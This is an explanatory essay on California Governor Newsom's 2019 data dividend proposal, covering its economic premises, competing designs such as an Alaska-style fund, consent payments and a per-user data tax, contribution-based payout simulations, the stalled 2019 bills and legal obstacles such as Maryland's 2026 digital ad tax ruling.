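# California's 2019 data dividend proposal and its relation to AI benefit-sharing schemes

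## What Newsom proposed in 2019 and what "data dividend" could mean

A data dividend is any scheme that returns to the public part of the money companies make from people's data, whether as cash, tax revenue or public services. Gavin Newsom made the phrase widely known on February 12, 2019, in his second month as governor of California, but the state never enacted such a dividend. People who now want the public to share in the profits of artificial intelligence face several of the questions Newsom left open, above all who should pay, who should be paid, and why.

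The proposal took up a few lines near the end of Newsom's first State of the State address, a speech mostly about rail, water, housing and health care. After announcing a commission on the future of work, Newsom said that technology companies earning billions from personal data had a duty to protect it. According to the official text of Newsom's *State of the State* (2019), he added that consumers ought to get part of the "wealth that is created" from it. He had asked his team for a proposal, he said, "because we recognize that your data has value, and it belongs to you." He did not specify who would pay, at what rate or in what form.

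Newsom's office gave reporters few details. KQED's *Gov. Gavin Newsom Wants Users to Profit From Online Data* reports that the office would not say who was leading the work, but pointed to a failed Washington state bill that would have taxed receipts from the sale of residents' personal data at 3.3 percent. According to StateScoop's *On 'data dividend' concept, California's Gov. Newsom searches for workable strategy*, a spokesman said the staff were still gathering ideas.

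### The law, the business and the earlier proposals

Newsom presented the dividend as a next step after the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), which the state had passed the previous June. The text of the act, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 375* (2018), gave residents the right, starting in January 2020, to ask a business what data it had collected about them, have the business delete it, and forbid the business to sell it.

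The act also bars a business from refusing service or charging more to people who use these rights, but the same section permits a price difference that is reasonably related to the value of the person's data. Businesses may also offer "payments to consumers as compensation" for collecting or selling their information, provided the person agrees beforehand and can withdraw. California law therefore already allowed companies to pay people for consent to use their data before Newsom spoke, but did not require them to. Voters later added rights to correct data and to limit the use of sensitive data, according to the California Attorney General's *California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA)* page, but the permission to pay remains in the California Legislature's *2023 California Code* (2023).

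Google and Facebook, the obvious targets, charged most users nothing. They recorded what people did on their services and used that data to improve the services and aim advertisements. Their paying customers were advertisers, as AFP's *Governor urges 'data dividend' to share tech wealth* (2019) noted. StateScoop reported that Google made $30 billion in profit in 2018 and Facebook made $22 billion. In the last quarter of that year, Facebook took in nearly $35 per user in the United States and Canada.

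Others had proposed sharing this money before Newsom did. Chris Hughes, a Facebook co-founder who left the company in 2007, used the words "data dividend" at a conference in April 2018. Quartz reported that he wanted a 5 percent tax on the gross revenues of companies that hold large amounts of personal data. He estimated that it would raise about $100 billion a year, or some $400 for every American adult. Raising that much would require taxing $2 trillion in revenue, so Hughes's list included banks and credit card companies as well as Facebook and Google.

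A second line of thought came from Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and author, and Glen Weyl, an economist, both then at Microsoft. Lanier had proposed paying people for their data in a 2013 book, *Who Owns the Future?*. He and Weyl then made an economic case with three co-authors in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, 2018), which argued that companies treat data as capital they created and so neglect users' part in producing it. In an essay with the same title, Lanier and Weyl described the large platforms as monopsonists, meaning buyers with so few rivals that they can hold down the price they pay. Because a single user who asks for more has no leverage, they wanted "data labor unions" that could bargain with the platforms and call strikes. They also raised the possibility of a minimum data wage.

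### The argument and its weak points

Newsom's justification is essentially that data has value and belongs to the person it is about, so companies owe that person a share of what they earn from it. Each step of this argument is open to doubt.

Data in bulk is worth a great deal to an advertising company, but the value of one person's data is much harder to measure. The news site Axios, whose figures KQED repeated, divided companies' revenue by their monthly users and got $7.37 for a Facebook user, $2.83 for a Twitter user and about 30 cents for a Reddit user. These averages attribute all of a company's revenue to its users' data, including revenue that its engineers and network helped produce. Will Rinehart made this objection in the American Action Forum's *A Dive Into Digital Dividends*, writing that advertising revenue does not measure the value of consumers' data. A stricter measure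 is the marginal value of data, which is how much a dataset's value would fall if the company lost one person's data. For a platform with hundreds of millions of users, that is probably close to zero.

The premise still holds, but in a different form. The value comes from pooling many people's data. The unofficial working group that formed in response to the speech later made this point central to its *Data Dividends Working Paper*. The value also depends on the platform. Jonker (2024) points out in *Is Data Labor?* that a user's data yields valuable predictions only when combined with the company's computing power, algorithms and map of social connections.

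"It belongs to you" is ambiguous. Jonker distinguishes a minimal sense, in which data belongs to you because it is about you, from the stronger claim that you own it. Newsom's proposal relied on something like the stronger claim. The CCPA gave Californians control over some uses of their data, which is less than ownership. Lanier and Weyl, who favored paying users, wrote that regulation would have to shift ownership rights to them, which implies that users did not yet have them. Much data also concerns several people at once. Lanier and Weyl give the example of tagging an old friend in a picture of her birthday. It is not obvious whether the resulting record belongs to the friend, the person who tagged her or the photographer.

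One objection to the last step is that users have already received their share as free services. The Internet Association, then the industry's trade group, made a similar point in response to Newsom, telling reporters that free and low-cost online services bring Californians "enormous benefits". A strong claim of ownership makes this objection harder to answer. If users own their data and exchange it for a free service, they have sold it and have no further claim on the buyer's profits. Lanier and Weyl answer that a buyer with monopsony power pays less than a competitive market would. That supports better terms for users but does not by itself show how large a dividend should be.

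A collective version of the argument avoids most of these difficulties. The Berggruen Institute's *A Data Dividend that Works* argues that the public should receive a fair share of the benefits of California's data economy because that economy could not exist without the public that generates the data. This argument does not require anyone to own or price an individual's data. Its weak point is the word "fair", since the data economy could not exist without electricity or engineers either, and electricity suppliers and engineers receive whatever price they can get.

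### Three readings of the phrase

By spring 2019, lawmakers and experts were using "data dividend" to mean at least three different things. The Los Angeles Times described them that May in *Newsom wants companies collecting personal data to share the wealth with Californians*.

| Reading | Who pays | Who receives | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fund like Alaska's | Companies, as a share of revenue paid to the state | All eligible residents | A regular payment out of the fund's investment earnings |
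| Payment for consent | The company that wants to sell the data | Each person who agrees | Cash or another reward |
| A redistributed tax | Companies, through a state tax | Consumers, by way of the state | Payments out of tax revenue |

Newsom's stated premises fit the second reading best, since the owner of the data is the natural person to be paid for consent. A tax doesn't depend on ownership, because a legislature can tax a company's revenue without deciding whose data produced it. People invoked the fund reading most readily, but it takes the most explaining.

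Alaska's oil lay on state land, and in 1969 the state sold drilling leases for $900 million, which it spent on infrastructure and social programs. In 1976, with far more oil income on the way, voters amended the constitution by 75,588 votes to 38,518 to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties and related income into a permanent fund. The legislature approved a yearly dividend in 1980, and the state sent the first checks, for $1,000, in 1982, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *A Legacy of Stewardship for Generations*.

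Alaska may invest the principal of its Permanent Fund but not spend it. Realized investment earnings go into a separate reserve, from which the legislature may draw up to 5 percent of the fund's average market value over five earlier years annually. For fiscal year 2027, the average is $79.9 billion and the draw is $4.0 billion, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska's Largest Renewable Financial Resource*. The draw pays for both state services and dividends. Legislators have set the size of the dividend in budget negotiations since 2017, as the Petersburg Pilot's *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on Oct. 3* (2024) explained. More than 600,000 Alaskans qualified for $1,000 each in 2025, according to the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Department of Revenue Announces 2025 Permanent Fund Dividend Amount* (2025). The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend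 Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026) lists the 2026 payment as $1,200, including $200 of energy relief.

Alaska's arrangement would be hard to copy in California because of the fund's size and the time needed to build it. The fund held $89.3 billion in April 2026. A fund that size would pay each of California's roughly 39 million people about $115 a year, even if the state spent the whole 5 percent draw on dividends. Hughes likened his plan to Alaska's, but his $400 payments would use up each year's tax revenue and leave nothing to invest, so in substance his plan is the redistributed tax. To pay $400 a year under Alaska's 5 percent rule, a fund would need $8,000 for every adult. Saving that much at Hughes's rate of collection would take twenty years, not counting investment gains.

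Ed Chau, the assemblyman who had carried the CCPA, welcomed Newsom's proposal in 2019 with the remark that people often call data "the new oil". The comparison has some merit. Farronato (2025), in *Data as the New Oil*, observes that both were raw inputs of little use until new technology could refine them. But oil is far easier to value, because it has a market price and a royalty is a percentage of the proceeds. The first difference that Stapp (2019) lists in *Why Data Is Not the New Oil* is that oil is rivalrous. Only one buyer can burn a given barrel, whereas any number of companies can use copies of the same data. A company that keeps its data and sells advertising space creates no price for the data, and Washington's proposed tax on data sales might not have applied to it. Companies estimate internally what their users' data are worth, but no state or federal agency oversaw these estimates,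 and officials in Sacramento had little idea of the sums, the Los Angeles Times reported.

The Alaska comparison also differs in who owns the resource. Alaska collects royalties as the landowner, whereas Newsom had told Californians that their data belonged to each of them, which gives the state no comparable claim.

### First reactions

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that had helped draft the CCPA, gave the proposal its warmest support. Its founder, James Steyer, took credit for seeding the idea and said the group expected to introduce legislation "in the coming weeks" (Mehrotra, 2019, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Wants Google, Facebook to Share Profits*). The group was then still looking for a legislator to carry the bill. State senator Henry Stern proposed a joint committee to study the question, and his proposal cleared a first committee in April. Stern thought of the dividend in collective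 terms, more as a matter of the technology companies' "broader public cost" than of the value of any one selfie.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2019), a Washington think tank sympathetic to the industry, warned that compulsory payment would wreck business models built on advertising and probably end many free services. It also predicted that payouts would be "vanishingly small", which is the stronger complaint. Facebook took in $35 per North American user for the quarter, so Hughes's 5 percent rate would have yielded $1.75 per user. Olaf Groth, a technology strategy adviser who was open to a dividend, also told the Los Angeles Times that a small percentage of revenue, split among so many customers, would probably be "too tiny to matter much". But a levy that small is unlikely to have driven companies as profitable as Google and Facebook to abandon free services.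 The danger was more plausible for bloggers and small businesses that depend on advertising, a concern the privacy lawyer Dominique Shelton Leipzig raised in the same article.

Privacy advocates objected on different grounds. Jeffrey Chester of the Center for Digital Democracy said that Newsom was "off to the wrong start" and that selling privacy "for a few bucks" would make the problem worse. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, hoped that Newsom did not mean pay-for-privacy, in which people get money or a discount for giving up control of their data. EFF attorney Adam Schwartz, quoted in the Benton Institute's *Privacy Groups Disturbed by California Governor's Data-Dividend Plan*, said the phrase had no clear meaning to the group, but if it meant pay-for-privacy, they were "very, very opposed". EFF regards privacy as a fundamental right, guaranteed by California's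 constitution. It argued that putting a price on privacy discourages everyone from exercising that right and divides people by income into privacy "haves" and "have-nots", because those who need the money will sell. EFF wanted the "dividend" to be stronger privacy law instead, including a rule that companies get consent before sharing data and a right for individuals to sue.

The objection applies in full only to payment for consent, where a person who refuses to let a company sell her data loses the money. Under a fund or a redistributed tax, she can refuse every company in the state and still receive the same check as her neighbor. The payment therefore gives her no reason to give up her rights, and it puts no more pressure on a poor household than on a rich one. A weaker worry is that a government paying residents from a tax on data businesses has some interest in those businesses collecting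 more data. This would matter less with a mature fund, which makes its payments from investments, but the fund would need years of the same tax revenue to reach that stage.

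## The working group's plan: tax companies and spend the money on public goods

Newsom left open who would pay a data dividend and who would benefit. The California Data Dividends Working Group (2020), which had no official standing, tried to settle both questions. It called itself an "ad-hoc team of scholars and practitioners without any political affiliation". The group circulated a discussion draft dated August 6, 2020, noting that it did not reflect the views of any organization.

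The Berggruen Institute, a Los Angeles think tank, later published the plan as a white paper. Its press release named four co-authors: Yakov Feygin, who worked on the Institute's Future of Capitalism program, and Brent Hecht, Hanlin Li and Nicholas Vincent, three computing researchers who had worked together at Northwestern University. Vincent dates the finished report to 2021. In a June 2020 talk, *Data Driven Economy for All*, Feygin, Hecht and colleagues had already argued for managing personal data as a commons instead of as individual property.

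The core of the plan stayed the same. The white paper's opening summary repeats most of the draft's word for word, although it now attributes the wealth to the "exploitation" of personal data, a harsher word than the draft used. The Institute also described the tax more specifically, as a per-user charge that only the most data-dependent companies would pay. The draft had left open whether to charge per user or take a percentage of revenue. The larger change was that the Institute put its name to the plan and promised to press California's legislature to act on it.

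### Why "our data" and not "my data"

The group argued that the public's claim is to "our data", not "my data", because data is valuable mainly when pooled. It compared one person's data to a single seam on a factory-made shirt, which nobody would buy on its own.

An invented example shows why this matters for payment. Suppose a navigation company earns $1 million a year selling live traffic reports for one highway, using location data from 1,000 drivers' phones. It needs data from about 50 phones to recognize a traffic jam, since the owner of a single stationary phone may have just parked. If one driver leaves, the company detects jams slightly later and loses perhaps $2 a year in sales, which is the marginal value of that driver's data. Paying every driver this amount would cost $2,000, or 0.2 percent of revenue. But if 960 drivers left together, the remaining 40 phones would be too few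 to detect jams, and the company would lose the entire $1 million.

Marginal value therefore greatly understates what the drivers contribute as a group. Dividing the $1 million equally would give them $1,000 each, but that overstates their contribution because it leaves nothing for the software and staff. Economists have a more careful method, the Shapley value, which averages a person's effect over every possible combination of the other contributors. The resulting shares add up to the value of the whole, but they are hard to compute. Vincent and Hecht (2023) point out in *Sharing the Winnings of AI with Data Dividends* that an exact answer requires training a separate model for every possible subset of the data. For 1,000 people, the number of subsets has 302 digits, so researchers have to estimate the shares from samples.

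The group accepted that in any single task, such as spotting traffic jams, each record added to the pool helps less than the one before. But it argued that a company with a huge general collection can supply data for whatever task comes next, which gives it a lasting advantage over newcomers. It acknowledged that studies of this advantage had produced mixed results.

Even if the group was right about pooling, that alone does not justify its preference for public goods, because an equal check for every resident would fit the idea of "our data" just as well. The preference has to depend more on the practical case against paying individuals. Pooling also does not determine who "we" are. Datasets of drivers or photographs rarely cover only one state, and Vincent and Hecht observe that paying all Californians equally amounts to valuing their data at one and everyone else's at zero.

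### Simulations of payment by contribution

One way to pay individuals is according to how much each person's data improves a company's predictions. Vincent, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Mapping the Potential and Pitfalls of "Data Dividends"*, simulated this on ten datasets, from credit records and heart disease cases to Amazon and Yelp reviews. They trained machine learning models on each one to classify cases, for example by whether a patient had heart disease. They then estimated how much a model's error on new cases would change if they removed a single training record. The largest dataset had 420,000 records, too many to retrain a model without each one in turn, so they used a mathematical shortcut called influence functions.

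Some records made the models worse, so their scores were negative. Charging people for bad data would be hard to defend, so the researchers tried four simple rules for turning scores into payments of zero or more. The table applies these rules to three invented people who share $100. One person's data harms the model (a score of −10), another's has no effect (0), and the third's helps slightly (+1).

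| Rule | Score −10 | Score 0 | Score +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise all scores until the lowest is zero | $0 | $48 | $52 |
| Ignore minus signs | $91 | $0 | $9 |
| Pay nothing for harmful data | $0 | $0 | $100 |
| Pay a double share at or above the median | $20 | $40 | $40 |

Ignoring minus signs is more reasonable than it looks, because a developer can learn from examples that confuse a model. A handwritten 7 with a bar through it, for instance, may confuse a model that has seen few of them.

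The simulated payouts varied as widely as the invented ones. The researchers measured their inequality with the Gini index, which runs from 0, when everyone gets the same amount, to 100, when one person gets everything. Where each person had contributed one record, raising all the scores produced nearly equal payments. Ignoring minus signs or paying nothing for harmful data pushed the index to around 80 in some cases, about twice the 39.1 for income in the United States. On Amazon and Yelp, where one person can write hundreds of reviews, payments were very unequal even when all the scores were raised. Adding up each reviewer's scores before raising them brought the index down to 1.6 or less.

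The payments also differed by sex, age and race. In a dataset used to predict income, ignoring minus signs gave the median man 2.5 times as much as the median woman. Paying nothing for harmful data produced the widest gaps, with the lower-paid group's median payment averaging 24 percent of the higher-paid group's.

These were simple models, and the shortcut was unreliable for the most complex of them. Its estimates correlated with the results of actual retraining at 0.93 for the simplest type of model, but at only 0.24 for neural networks. The simulations also left out people's other income, so an unequal payout could still reduce inequality if the largest payments went to poor people. The main finding, that the conversion rule largely decides who gets the money, is still convincing because it depends so little on precise scores. The rule that spreads payments most evenly gives almost the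 same result as a fixed amount per record, which requires no scoring.

Vincent and Hecht later found the same sensitivity in the scores themselves. In synthetic data, the most helpful record improved accuracy by about 7 percentage points when they emphasized its effect on a small dataset and by 0.7 points when they emphasized its effect on a larger one, and neither emphasis is the correct one.

The working group cited the 2019 simulations when it rejected paying people according to their contribution. It also raised the privacy concern that people who needed money would change their behavior to produce more data.

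### How the tax would work

The group proposed a data dependence tax based on the number of Californians whose data a company stores, a rough measure of how much the company depends on data. This avoids pricing individual data.

The company would first count those people and report the number with its tax return, subject to random audits. The group borrowed from the CCPA and proposed to count anyone a company can recognize over time through a cookie, a device number or a similar identifier, even if the company later anonymizes the record. Counting only registered accounts would miss people who never signed up but whose information the company can still collect. A ride-hailing service would count its passengers but not its drivers.

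The state would then work out how much of the company's revenue to attribute to California. It already does something similar for corporate income tax, using the location of sales, and the group wanted to consider both the share of revenue earned in California and the share of users who live there. Moving a headquarters to Nevada would not change either figure. The group chose revenue over profit because many technology companies forgo profit for years to grow.

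Finally, the state would apply a set of tax brackets, with no tax on the first group of users. The group set no rates, so the ones in this example are invented. Suppose a social network has worldwide revenue of $10 billion, with 12 percent of its revenue and 8 percent of its users in California. Averaging the two shares assigns 10 percent of the revenue, or $1 billion, to the state. If the company has 20 million California users, that is $50 per user. Suppose also that the first million users are untaxed, and that the rate is 1 percent on revenue from the next nine million and 2 percent on revenue from the rest. The company would owe $4.5 million on the middle bracket and $10 million on the top one, or $14.5 million in total.

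The group also proposed a separate flat tax on sales of personal data, with no exemptions for small companies. This would stop companies from selling off data to reduce their user counts, and it would reach data brokers, which buy and sell personal information. It would raise much less from the largest platforms, which mostly keep their data and sell advertising space, although the group sometimes described targeted advertising as a sale of data.

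In *Data Dividend Proposals Would Leave Consumers As the Ones Who Pay*, a paper for the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, Wilford and Moylan (2021) object that a tax on revenue ignores profit margins. If the invented social network makes a profit of $300 million on its California revenue, the tax takes less than 5 percent of that profit. A supermarket chain with the same revenue, 20 million loyalty-card holders and a profit of $10 million would owe more than its entire profit. The group expected brackets to protect businesses with few customers, such as car dealers, but they would not protect a low-margin business with many customers. The user count is also a flawed measure of dependence on data, because a customer with a loyalty card counts as much as a user with a decade of search history.

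### Rising or falling rates

The group contradicted itself about the brackets. In the main text, it wanted to tax "user-heavy firms at a higher rate", as in the example above. In an appendix on the tax's mechanics, it proposed that each new bracket of users face a lower rate than the last. It argued that falling rates would encourage companies to keep growing and would match the declining usefulness of extra data in any one task. It still expected larger companies to pay a higher rate overall.

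Reversing the two invented rates shows the problem. Each company below takes in $50 per California user, and the percentages show the tax as a share of its California revenue.

| California users | Rates rise from 1% to 2% | Rates fall from 2% to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | $2 million (0.8%) | $4 million (1.6%) |
| 10 million | $4.5 million (0.9%) | $9 million (1.8%) |
| 20 million | $14.5 million (1.45%) | $14 million (1.4%) |

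With falling rates, the largest company pays a smaller share of its revenue than a company a quarter of its size. The tax exemption for the first million users can offset this, since it covers a smaller share of a large company's users, but only if the rates fall very gently. The top bracket's rate would have to be above 1.8 percent, just under the previous bracket's 2 percent, for the largest companies always to pay the largest share. A legislature that wanted the biggest platforms to bear the main burden, as the group did, should use rising rates instead of those in the appendix.

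A bill in the New York State Senate for the 2025–26 session would charge companies each month for every New Yorker above one million whose data they collect, starting at 5 cents a person. In the 2021 version, the rate rose to 50 cents for each person above ten million, according to the Business Council of New York State (2021). A company with data on 15 million New Yorkers would have owed $4.75 million a month, regardless of its revenue.

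Chicago has enacted a simpler tax of this kind. Since January 2026, social media companies have owed the city 50 cents a month for each Chicagoan beyond the first 100,000 whose data they collect (Reed Smith, *NetChoice is first to challenge Chicago's social media amusement tax*, 2026). The city expected to raise $31 million a year for mental health programs (Capitol Fax, *Big Tech sues over Chicago social media tax*, 2026). In June, it was still leaving the money out of its budget because of a court challenge (Beecher Local, *Social media platforms challenge Chicago tax; Pritzker confident in statewide plan*, 2026).

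### The arithmetic against checks

The California Data Dividends Working Group considered equal yearly payments to all residents and advised against them, mainly because they would be tiny. California expected $13.1 billion in corporate tax in 2019. The group assumed that a modest data tax would bring in another 10 percent, or $1.31 billion. That is about $33 for each of 40 million residents, or about $100 for each of 13 million households.

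Paying every resident $1,000 a year, a typical check in Alaska, would cost $40 billion. That is about 30 times the assumed revenue and three times all the corporate tax California expected to collect. The group used 10 percent as an illustration and did not derive it from a tax rate or from the revenue of the companies that would pay. The $33 per resident is therefore an indication of how little a modest tax would provide, not a forecast of what this one would raise.

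The group also objected that revenue from a data tax would fall in a recession, but residents would still expect their checks. Legislators might then cut schools or services for the poor to keep paying them. The group believed this had happened in Alaska.

Public spending would let the state concentrate the $1.31 billion on particular needs. The group preferred to spend it on education (including student debt relief), public internet access, and "baby bonds", which are savings accounts that the state opens for children at birth. It cited a plan by the economists Darrick Hamilton and William Darity that would give $50,000 to $60,000 to each newborn in the poorest quarter of families by wealth and $20,000 to $25,000 to others, to be spent on education, housing or a business once they turned 18. At $50,000 each, $1.31 billion would cover about 26,000 newborns a year. That would make a large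 difference to those children, but California then had more than 400,000 births a year, so the money would fall far short of funding the plan.

### The board, the trusts and the cooperatives

The group wanted California to create a Data Relations Board because it thought a tax alone would not change an economy in which a few platforms hold most of the data. The board would study the data economy, recommend rules and decide which companies count as data-dependent. The group modeled it on the federal Environmental Protection Agency, which regulates air pollution and funds research that can justify new rules. Having a board would let the state start with a crude user count and replace it with a better measure later. The board would also be a natural target for lobbying, since its classifications would determine which companies pay the tax.

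The board would run public data trusts, legal bodies that hold data on the public's behalf. A trust would start with the state's own records and make them available to businesses, free or for a fee. Companies that added useful, non-personal data of their own would receive a credit against the tax. The group wanted to give startups access to data that only large platforms can now collect. The board would have to screen each contribution, because companies might claim credits for worthless data and because outsiders can sometimes identify people in records that appear anonymous. The group acknowledged this second risk.

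Data cooperatives would bargain on behalf of their members, much as a union does. Members would give a cooperative the exclusive right to negotiate over certain kinds of their data, and the cooperative would have a legal duty to act in their interests. Its power would come from members acting together. In the traffic example, losing one driver would cost the company $2 a year, but a cooperative of 960 drivers could shut down the product. Cooperatives could share income with members but would not have to. MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative for medical data, pays its members nothing. In another existing cooperative, the Driver's Seat Cooperative, ride-hailing drivers share a dataset, according to Stanford HAI's *Data Cooperatives Could Give Us More Power Over Our Data*.

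The group suggested that cooperative members should count less toward the tax, or not at all, so that a platform would either bargain with its users or pay the state. The size of this incentive depends on the tax rates. If half of the invented social network's 20 million users joined cooperatives and dropped out of the calculation, its tax would fall from $14.5 million to $4.5 million. A saving of $1 per member is unlikely to persuade a company to deal with a cooperative that bargains hard. If the incentive did work, the state would lose money for schools and baby bonds, and the gains would go to cooperative members.

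### Is it still a dividend?

A dividend usually means money that owners receive from an enterprise, and most of the group's plan does not fit that definition. Wilford and Moylan complain that the idea "quickly morphed" from payments to users into a new source of money for governments. Vincent and Hecht use the term more broadly, for any program that compensates people or groups, including with goods and services, for data they have already contributed.

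The group defended the name by arguing that a data dividend differs from a general business tax because it taxes companies according to their reliance on data. This is reasonable, but residents benefit only if the money adds to what the state would have spent anyway. A legislature could give a college $10 million from the data tax and withdraw $10 million of its other funding. The college would be no better off, and its students would have no way to tell, whereas a resident who receives a check can at least see how much she got.

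Baby bonds come closest to a dividend in the ordinary sense. Each child would have an account with a known balance and a right to spend it, but the benefit would go to future adults rather than the people whose data the companies had already used.

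## Why no data dividend was enacted

California's legislature never voted on a data dividend in 2019, because it had no proposal to vote on. As far as the public record shows, Newsom's staff never published one, and no legislator introduced the bill that Common Sense Media had promised. Lawmakers considered three related bills that year, but none would have taxed companies or paid residents.

### The missing proposals

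Common Sense Media was reportedly drafting legislation soon after the speech, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *California’s Governor Signals Potential Threat to Businesses’ Use of Consumer Data*. The Los Angeles Times reported that by May, Newsom had assigned a team to work with data scientists and legislators, and Jaron Lanier was meeting lawmakers to discuss possible models.

Later in 2019, the Pacific Research Institute's *California “Data Dividend” Plan Would Hurt Consumers, Increase Government Power* complained that Newsom had given almost no details in February and "few to none since". A 2024 Los Angeles Times column, *Newsom and lawmakers bow to Google, sticking it to the news industry*, concluded that "nothing came of" the idea. The staff may have written a plan and shelved it, but if so, it has not surfaced.

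### The three bills of 2019

| Bill and sponsor | What it would have created | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AB 950, Marc Levine | A duty to disclose what consumers' data is worth, and a commission on how to measure it | Did not become law |
| SB 730, Henry Stern | A commission on regulating and taxing technology and sharing its benefits | Stopped in the Assembly, August 30, 2019 |
| SB 752, Henry Stern | A similar commission and, in an early version, a joint legislative committee | Stopped in the Senate, May 16, 2019; formally dead February 3, 2020 |

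None of the bills contains the words "data dividend". The closest in subject was AB 950, *Consumer privacy protection* (California Legislature, 2019), which Levine introduced eight days after Newsom's speech and which was never amended. It would have required businesses to post the average monetary value of a consumer's data and update it every 90 days. Companies that sold data would also have had to tell any consumer who asked the actual price they received for that consumer's data. A new commission was to advise legislators by January 2021 on how to calculate the value of consumer data. If the bill had passed in 2019, companies would have had to start publishing figures about a year before the commission's advice was due.

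Steyer had called for consumers to know what their data was worth and to share in the profits. AB 950 would have met the first demand, but there is no evidence that it was the bill his group had promised.

The original text of SB 730, the California Legislature's *Commission on the Future of Work* (2019), proposed a body to study technology's effects on workers and had no connection to data. It resembled the commission Newsom had announced in the same speech as the data dividend. Stern later changed the proposed body into a Commission on Tech Equity. Under the final version, the California Legislature's *Commission on Tech Equity* (2019), the governor's five appointees would have included one from a company that sells consumer data and one from a privacy or civil rights group. The commission would have recommended policies on "taxation, and fair distribution" and proposed ways to give technology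 and data companies "an equity stake in the future of California". That phrase could cover anything from giving the public company shares to paying for schools.

No one voted against the bill in any recorded vote. It passed the Senate 38–0 on May 28 and cleared two Assembly committees, 7–0 and 8–0. The Assembly Appropriations Committee then put it on its suspense file, a list of bills with significant costs that are decided on together, and held it there on August 30. LegiScan's *Commission on Tech Equity* (2019) lists neither a vote nor a reason for that decision.

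Stern introduced SB 752 as a trivial edit to the CCPA. On April 8 he replaced that text with a plan for a commission and an 18-member joint committee, set out in the California Legislature's *The California Master Plan on Tech Equity* (2019). He appears to have removed the joint committee on April 22, but the Los Angeles Times still described the bill in May as a plan for a joint committee to study a data dividend. The bill cleared two committees the week of April 22, but Senate Appropriations held it on May 16, according to Plural Policy's *The California Master Plan on Tech Equity* (2019). Senate Appropriations approved SB 730 the same day. Both bills ended up proposing a Commission on Tech Equity, so the committee may have held SB 752 because it was a duplicate.

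### Explanations for 2019

Both of Stern's bills had stalled months before the pandemic began, so it does not explain their failure, though it may have discouraged a second attempt. Legislators introduced more than 65 bills affecting privacy in early 2020 and then cut back drastically as the state's budget worsened, according to the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2020 California Legislative Session Privacy Recap* (2020). The working group circulated its draft that August, in the last month of the session.

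Industry lobbying is a plausible explanation, but the evidence from 2019 is thin. Google reported lobbying on AB 950 in the first quarter and on SB 730 in each of the first three. SB 730 was one of 24 bills on Google's list in the quarter when it died. TechNet, a trade group, reported lobbying on both of Stern's bills, and Consumer Reports also reported lobbying on SB 730. The disclosures, collected in the California Target Book's *Commission on Tech Equity* (2019), do not show whether a group supported or opposed a bill.

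Many of the same people were also working on the CCPA. Companies wanted to narrow the law before it took effect, while privacy advocates wanted to strengthen it. In April the advocates lost a bill that would have required companies to get permission before collecting data, and six industry-backed bills were still pending in May. This fight must have taken time from Common Sense Media. But Stern's bill, SB 730, still got through the Assembly's privacy committee, so the fight better explains why there was no Common Sense bill than why Stern's failed.

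The privacy movement's opposition had a similarly limited effect. The movement objected to paying people for giving up their privacy, which none of the three bills would have done. Its opposition could still have deterred Newsom's staff from proposing payment for consent, since groups that had supported the CCPA were already pledging to fight such a plan.

The explanation best supported by the record is that "data dividend" had no agreed meaning. The governor's office was still looking for a concept in February, lawmakers were discussing at least three in May, and Stern's bills left the choice to a commission. Bob Hertzberg, a state senator who had co-authored the CCPA, called the dividend "a hard problem to solve". The difficulty of valuing data contributed to this, as AB 950's commission suggests, but it mainly hindered paying individuals, not taxing revenue.

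Disagreement among outsiders does not fully explain why no data dividend was enacted. Governors often announce vague ideas that their staff then turn into bills, and Newsom could still have chosen one version. But each version had political drawbacks. Privacy groups would have been angered by payment for consent, even though it required no tax. A tax would have avoided most of their objections but faced legal hurdles that a commission did not.

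### The hurdles for a tax

California requires a two-thirds vote of each house of the legislature to raise a tax, or 27 of 40 senators and 54 of 80 Assembly members. On the day SB 730 passed, the Senate had 28 Democrats. If Republicans had opposed a data tax, Senate Democrats could have lost only one vote and still passed it.

A tax would then have had to withstand legal challenges. The federal Internet Tax Freedom Act bars states from taxing electronic commerce in ways they do not generally tax similar goods or services sold by other means. The Commerce Clause of the US Constitution also limits state taxes on business that crosses state lines. Among other things, such a tax must be fairly apportioned, as the California Senate Committee on Revenue and Taxation's *Income Taxation* (2024) explains. This means a state may tax only its own share of a company's activity.

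Maryland has provided the best test of these limits. In 2021 it became the first state to tax digital advertising revenue, intending to spend the money on schools. The tax applied to companies with at least $100 million in worldwide revenue and $1 million from digital advertising in Maryland. On August 14, 2026, the Maryland Tax Court ruled for Apple, Google and the streaming service Peacock and ordered refunds with interest, according to Alston & Bird's *Maryland Tax Court Invalidates Digital Advertising Gross Revenues Tax* (2026).

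The court found that the tax violated the Internet Tax Freedom Act because Maryland has no comparable tax on billboards, print or broadcast advertising. It rejected the state's argument that digital advertising was a different kind of service, reasoning that all advertising has the same purpose, to make an impression that leads to a sale or some other action.

The court held that the tax violated the Commerce Clause and the Due Process Clause because its rate rose with a company's worldwide revenue. If two companies each sold $10 million of digital advertising in Maryland, but one earned $200 million worldwide and the other $20 billion, the larger company would pay a higher rate because of business it did elsewhere. In Peacock's case, the court also held that the exemption for news and broadcast companies violated the First Amendment, partly because the law did not define "news".

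The working group's data dependence tax would probably do better on apportionment, because both its brackets and the revenue it taxes depend on a company's business in California. The Internet Tax Freedom Act poses a greater legal risk. It helps that the tax doesn't single out online business, since it would cover a supermarket with loyalty cards as well as a social network. But a social network could argue that a billboard owner sells the same service and pays no tax because it holds no personal data. That argument might succeed if a court judged the similarity of services by their purpose, as Maryland's did.

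The Maryland court suggested that a uniform sales tax on all advertising might have survived. Alston & Bird consider Washington State's sales tax, which covers both digital and most other advertising, the closest existing model. Such a tax would be legally safer because it has little to do with data, but that would also make it harder to call a data dividend.

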